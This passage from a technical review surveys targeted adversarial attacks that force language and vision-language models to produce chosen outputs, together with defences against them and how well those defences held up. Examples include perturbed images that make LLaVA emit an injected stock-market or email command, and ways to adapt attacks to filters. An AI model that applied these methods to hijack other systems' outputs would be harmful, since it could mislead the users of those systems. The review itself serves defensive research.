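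Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, attacked a chatbot trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. Without access to its weights, they trained a second seq2seq model to take a desired reply and write a message that might produce it. They first trained this model on 160,000 messages paired with the chatbot's replies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it when the chatbot's answer came close to the target. In the full attack, they generated up to 200 messages for each target, sent them all to the chatbot, and kept the best.

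The attack counts as successful here if the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of the reply and the target is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded about 80% to 100% of the time, but that threshold is low. When the targets were human replies of seven to ten words, Liu and colleagues also gave the chatbot the messages that people had originally answered with those replies. Its answers had an average similarity of 0.566 to the targets without any attack.

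| Message sent to the chatbot | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The original human message | 0.566 |
| One crafted message | 0.588 |
| Best of 50 crafted messages | 0.709 |
| Best of 200 crafted messages | 0.726 |

Most of the gain came from trying many messages. Liu and colleagues didn't test the best of 200 ordinary tweets, so the table doesn't show how much crafting the messages helped. The chatbot's own replies were again easier targets than replies written by humans.

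Some attacks did produce the exact target. The message "You weren't invited" got the reply "i was there", which matched the target except for a full stop, but is also a sensible answer to that message. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a model attack in the true sense, since the input doesn't have to stay close to an original. *Chat as Expected* (2020) also uses reinforcement learning to write messages that make a dialogue model produce chosen words or whole replies.

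### Which next words a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied larger language models and tried to force only a single next token. They put a prompt of up to ten chosen tokens in front of Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and tried to make a given token the model's most likely continuation. For the longer prompts they used a gradient-guided search that replaces tokens, much like the trigger search. These are the results for Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters.

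| Target token | Reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% |
| A token from a random rank in the vocabulary | 46.4% |

Rank matters, since tokens from the top 75 were about twice as easy to reach as random ones. Among the random tokens that the search reached, however, the required prompt length was almost unrelated to rank. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

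These percentages are lower limits. Ten tokens from Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 can form about 10⁴⁸ prompts, and the search tried only a tiny share of them. Prompts that it missed may reach more of the random tokens.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs of a self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, are out of reach. The theorem assumes a fixed text of m tokens, k added tokens, and a limit on the length of every input vector. Take the layer's output for the fixed text alone, and measure the part of it at right angles to the desired output. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position,

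length of that part > k × γ

where γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the limits on vector length. In other words, k tokens can cancel only so much of the fixed text's influence. The theorem covers the vectors that one layer produces. It doesn't identify a word that a complete model can never write.

### Does every output have an input?

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers almost always have this property. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that most long token sequences have no prompt that produces them. The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs and outputs.

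| Theorem | Inputs | Outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surjectivity of transformers | any vectors, exact arithmetic | one vector per position, all in a single pass | some input gives every output |
| Two-step generation | any vectors, exact arithmetic | two vectors, with the first fed back to produce the second | some outputs have no input |
| Limited precision | any vectors of limited length, finite precision | token sequences under greedy decoding | most long sequences have no input |

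Jiang and Haghtalab's central theorem covers layers of the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and f is any continuous function. The added x is a residual connection, which carries the input past f unchanged. Because normalised vectors have a limited length, f(LN(x)) can't exceed some bound M.

If x were a single number, g(x) would be x plus something between −M and M. As x moved from far below zero to far above it, g(x) would too, without jumps, so it would pass through every value. For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point fixed. For any output y, the function F(x) = y − f(LN(x)) maps a sufficiently large ball into itself, so some x satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), which means g(x) = y.

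GPT-style transformers are built from surjective layers, and a stack of surjective layers is itself surjective. To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2's last layer to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained.

An attacker who types text can't use this result directly. The input vectors needn't correspond to words, and in the demonstration the whole sentence came from a single pass instead of being generated word by word. Jiang and Haghtalab point out both limits and prove that surjectivity fails once the first output vector becomes the next input. The residual connection carries that vector forward and the other terms can add only a limited amount, so the second output can't be far from the first.

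This negative result doesn't show that any sentence is impossible either. A real language model feeds back the embedding of the output word, not the raw output vector, and many different vectors produce the same word.

Meyer and colleagues count token sequences instead. Suppose a prompt has m vectors with d numbers each, r limits the size of these vectors, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε. Greedy decoding gives one output per distinguishable prompt, so the number of different outputs is at most

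(1 + 2r/ε)^(d × m)

A vocabulary of V tokens can form Vⁿ sequences of length n. Some of these must be unreachable once n exceeds

m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) ÷ ln V

With d = 1,000, V = 50,000 and 1 + 2r/ε = 1,000, the limit is about 640 output tokens per prompt vector. In Meyer and colleagues' experiments, the limit was less than ten times what real models could do. They also prove that the number of reachable sequences is finite even with prompts of any length. Sampling doesn't remove these limits, because no decoding method can produce an unreachable sequence with a probability above 50%.

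For a typed prompt, counting gives a tighter limit. Ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 50,000 of the possible 11-token outputs, because there are 50,000 times as many outputs as prompts. But nearly all of those outputs are nonsense, so an attacker can't determine by counting alone whether a particular sensible sentence is reachable.

Surjectivity is also easy to confuse with injectivity, which means that different inputs never give the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts lead to different internal representations. A prompt can therefore in principle be recovered from the model's internal state, but this doesn't mean that every output has a prompt that produces it.

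### An input that exists and an input close to the original

Jiang and Haghtalab stress that their theorem proves an input exists but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. For a modern chatbot, finding one can be trivial, because a user can ask it to repeat a sentence, and the chatbot makes no error by doing so. Attacks such as Seq2Sick are harder because they must find an input close to a given text, a condition that none of these theorems includes.

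Counting both nearby inputs and possible outputs supports Cheng and colleagues' claim better than counting outputs alone. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, changing two words of a 30-word text allows about 4 × 10¹¹ different texts, while the same vocabulary can form about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word outputs. The altered texts can therefore produce only a minute fraction of those outputs, however good the search is.

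An input image for Show-and-Tell has 268,203 colour values. Changing each by at most one brightness step allows roughly 10¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰ different images. This is far more than an attacker could ever try, though possibly none of them produces a given caption.

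## Defences and how far they have been tested against chosen outputs

Every successful targeted attack also makes the model err, so an untargeted test can put an upper limit on targeted success, but only if the untargeted attack is strong and the researchers count errors input by input. A good test also includes attackers who know about the defence, because an attack built for an undefended model may fail for a reason the attacker could easily work around.

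### Training a translator on altered text

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, paired with the correct outputs. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried it on their character-level translators. For each batch, they used the current model's gradients to pick a damaging edit for every word, and made all the edits at once. They used replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps in the same proportions as in a collection of real typing errors. The model then trained on both the original and the altered sentences, which tripled the training time.

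These are the BLEU scores for French to English, measured against human translations.

| Training text | Unaltered test text | Real typing errors | Scrambled words | Edits chosen with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 37.5 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Original and gradient-chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 7.8 | 31.9 |
| Gradient-chosen edits, real errors and scrambled words | 37.8 | 30.3 | 34.4 | 30.0 |

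Training on gradient-chosen edits recovered most of the quality lost under attack, with almost no loss on ordinary text. It raised the score under attack from 5.5 to 26.5 for German and from 5.9 to 19.4 for Czech.

The attacker in the last column could read the model's weights but used the same method as in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't run their stronger searches against the trained models. Their test was also untargeted, so it doesn't show that mute or push attacks would fail, since a translation can keep most of its BLEU score while one chosen word changes. The push attack on "Wettbewerb" also put all its edits into one word, and the result looks more like the scrambled words in the table, on which the model trained with gradient-chosen edits scored only 7.8.

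### Replacing the image encoder

LLaVA and several other vision-language models get their image features from a CLIP encoder. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained only this encoder, using a method they call FARE. For each training image, the program looks for the small change that moves the encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the unaltered image. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance:

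loss = maximum over permitted changes of ‖new encoder(altered image) − original encoder(unaltered image)‖²

The permitted changes include no change at all, so a low loss means the new encoder also gives unaltered images nearly the same features as the old one did. The language model can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. FARE needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered images to the names of ImageNet classes, which can distort the features of things outside those classes.

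Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA output six strings, including a web link, "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing" and a command to send an email. They used 25 photographs for each string and counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact string. The attacker had full access to the defended model and took 10,000 gradient steps. With only 500 steps, the attack succeeded much less often, so a shorter test would have overstated the protection.

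The limits in the table are in brightness steps out of 255. CIDEr compares captions with captions written by people, and higher is better.

| Encoder, with its training limit | String forced, limit 2 | String forced, limit 4 | CIDEr, unaltered photographs | CIDEr, untargeted attack, limit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 0% | 3.3% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
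| FARE, 2 | 0% | 2.0% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 0% | 0% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 4 | 0% | 0% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

None of the 150 attacks produced its chosen string. This is strong evidence that exact strings are hard to force on the defended models, because the attacker optimised against each model directly, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The attacks could still do a lot of damage, since even the best defended model lost more than half of its caption score (last column).

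The strings also had nothing to do with the photographs, and a wrong word closer to the scene might be easier to force. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an untargeted attack with a limit of 2 that made LLaVA with a FARE encoder describe a crane as a giraffe. Nobody had chosen the giraffe in advance, but forcing one wrong object is easier than forcing a sentence about the stock market.

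Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds a second one, which trains the encoder to match the altered image's features more closely to the image's own caption than to the most similar other caption in the batch. In the crane example, the DAFT encoder led to a correct caption. They report that DAFT does better than FARE under attack at classification, captioning and answering questions about images, but the attacks they illustrate are untargeted.

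### Larger encoders and larger changes

FARE trains for only two passes through ImageNet, to preserve what CLIP has already learned. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, argue that such short training limits the protection. They took encoders adversarially trained on web collections of billions of images and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Under an untargeted attack with a limit of 8, the largest encoder gave a CIDEr score of 47.1, compared with 18.0 for FARE. On unaltered photographs, it scored 110.4, compared with 117.3 for FARE.

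*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* continues this work and includes white-box attacks with chosen captions. The researchers used three target captions on each of 25 photographs, again with 10,000 steps. The attacks succeeded almost every time with the original CLIP encoder. A FARE encoder trained for a limit of 4 gave partial protection at that limit, but the attacks largely succeeded at 8. This encoder was a new version for larger images, so its results needn't exactly match the zeros in the earlier table.

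An encoder adversarially trained on captioned images from the web withstood the attacks at both limits. On ordinary photographs from MSCOCO, its CIDEr score was 120.3, slightly below the original CLIP's 121.3. The type of training data seems to matter as well as the amount, because in the untargeted tests this encoder did better than larger ones that had received further adversarial training on ImageNet.

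Adversarial training of the language model doesn't make up for a vulnerable encoder. With the original CLIP encoder, this training lowered the average caption score on unaltered photographs from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strongest attack was zero. With the robust encoder, the same training raised the score under attack slightly, from 41.6 to 43.5.

The targeted tests stop at a limit of 8, half of what M-Attack uses against commercial models. FARE's protection failed when the limit rose from 4 to 8, so the stronger encoders may not hold at 16.

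Changing the prompt would take fewer resources than changing the encoder. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes methods that learn a robust text prompt without changing the model's weights. Warning the model in the prompt seems to help very little. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* tested prompts that told LLaVA the image might be altered, or definitely was, and found only marginal gains with the original encoder under a strong untargeted attack.

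### Checking spelling and fluency

According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that translation models remained vulnerable to misspelled inputs even when a spell-checker processed the text first. The tests used typing errors and random changes, not attacks designed to produce a chosen output.

Mute and push attacks might be easier to detect than to repair. Their misspellings are always outside the model's vocabulary, so a dictionary check would catch most of them, though it would also wrongly flag many names and German compounds. A program probably couldn't correct a word as garbled as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". A spell-checker also doesn't stop attacks such as Seq2Sick, which use correctly spelled words.

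A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, is better suited to those attacks. It would probably catch many of Seq2Sick's attempts to force two keywords, since these more than tripled the average perplexity. However, an attacker who knows about the filter can include the language model's score in the search, as GBDA, TWGA and the two-phase attack on translation difficulty already do. None of these attacks was used to test a filter, so they don't show what share of targeted attacks would get through.

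### Cleaning the image

Image filters are meant to remove the attacker's changes before the model processes the image. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested four filters against SGHA-Attack with a budget of 8. Bit reduction rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. ComDefend uses a neural network to compress and rebuild the image. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images.

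The table shows how often the answer still reached the attacker's target.

| Model | No filter | Bit reduction | JPEG | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.7% | 74.4% | 25.1% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
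| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Wang, Luo and colleagues describe the attack as robust to these defences. It reached the target more often than the attacks they compared it with in nearly every case, but DiffPure stopped most of its attempts on every model. Bit reduction is the weak filter here, probably because its 16 levels are 17 brightness steps apart. A change of 8 steps therefore moves nearly half of the values to a different level, and the filter enlarges those changes instead of removing them.

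Filters were better at blocking the attacker's chosen answer than at preventing errors. After images were filtered with DiffPure, LLaVA's answer reached the target in 11.9% of cases but was wrong in 37.4%. The filter itself may have caused some of those errors, but the results can't show this because they don't include unaltered images put through the same filters.

The paper calls these tests "defense-aware", but the attack doesn't include any of the filters. An attacker who expected JPEG compression could apply an approximation of it at every step and optimise the image that comes out. The success rates in the table are therefore better read as results for an attacker who doesn't know which filter is in use.

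Adding random noise to the image is a simpler defence, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* tests it on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Noise disturbs the features of attacked images much more than those of ordinary ones, and moves them back towards the features of the unaltered photograph, raising the cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. Scores for captions and answers under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, while performance on ordinary images hardly changed.

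This test did include an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged the loss over several noisy copies of the image, so that the change would work despite the noise. The defence still helped. The researchers say the benefit doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers with less knowledge. The attacks were again untargeted, so the results don't include a success rate for forced captions.

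### Proofs that cover every permitted word

The results of all these tests depend on the strength of the attack. A certificate instead proves that no combination of permitted changes can alter the model's answer. In 2019, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues developed such certificates for text.

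The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that adds up one number per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose each word has a fixed list of permitted replacements. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Its number | Permitted replacements | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 2.0 | pleasant (1.4), cute (0.9) | 0.9 |
| little | −0.2 | small (−0.3), minor (−0.6) | −0.6 |
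| film | 0.1 | movie (0.0), picture (0.2) | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.9 | | 0.3 |

The worst combination still totals 0.3, so all 27 versions of the phrase remain positive. Proving this takes only the lowest number for each word, so there is no need to check every version. This matters for longer texts, because 100 words with five options each can form about 10⁷⁰ versions.

A neural network does more than add up the words in a text, so interval bound propagation works out a range for every number inside the network, layer by layer. If one input lies between 0 and 1 and another between 0.5 and 1, then twice the first minus the second must lie between −1 and 1.5. The text is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method ignores connections between the numbers. An uncertified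 text may therefore still be safe, so the share of texts that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower limit on accuracy under any permitted attack.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence, and it rules out every error, including misclassification as the attacker's chosen class. To rule out only the chosen class, it's enough to prove that some other class always scores higher, which should be possible for more texts.

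The guarantee covers only replacements on the permitted list, though. A certificate for synonyms does not cover the changes made by Liang and colleagues, who inserted "historic" into a text about a stock exchange and changed "film" to "flim".

None of the defences tested above on translators or captioners comes with a certificate that the output's words will stay the same when the input is perturbed. In principle, one could certify greedy decoding word by word, proving that the first word never changes, then that the second never changes given the first, and so on. But a translation often should change when the source does. If "assists" replaces "helps", a correct translator may choose a different German verb that is just as good, and it would then fail the test.

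A proof that a particular wrong word can never appear would be more useful, but it would have to cover every beginning of the sentence that the permitted edits could produce, because the scores of later words depend on the words before them. It would also need a rule for when the word is wrong, and the difficulty of defining one makes forced-word attacks hard to judge as well.

### Misleading an imitator

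A translation service can also try to make its model harder to copy, since a good copy helps an attacker find inputs that work on the original. Wallace and colleagues designed a defence that sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction:

1. Generate the usual translation and 100 alternatives.
2. Discard every alternative whose BLEU score against the usual translation is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
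3. For each remaining alternative, compute the gradient that an imitator would get by training on it.
4. Return the alternative whose gradient points furthest away from the gradient of the usual translation.

The service has no access to the imitator's weights, so it computes the gradients on ten saved versions of a translation model. It returns the usual translation if no alternative passes the threshold or if the difference in direction is too small to be useful.

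At one setting, the defence lowered the service's own BLEU score by 0.8 points, from 34.6 to 33.8, and the imitator's by 1.8, from 34.5 to 32.7. Every request also takes much more computation, because the service has to generate 100 alternatives and compute their gradients.

Wallace and colleagues tested the defence against their nonsense attack, which garbles a sentence without changing the model's translation of it. Without the defence, 38% of the attacks built on the copy also worked on the original. With it, the rate was 32.5%, 29.5% or 27.0%, depending on the threshold. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of such attacks. Measured against that baseline, the defence removed about a fifth to two fifths of the advantage that copying had given the attacker.

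Wallace and colleagues didn't repeat the test with targeted flips, which have to introduce a wrong word instead of preserving an existing translation. They also trained their imitation model on whatever translations it received, without trying to detect or correct the misleading ones.
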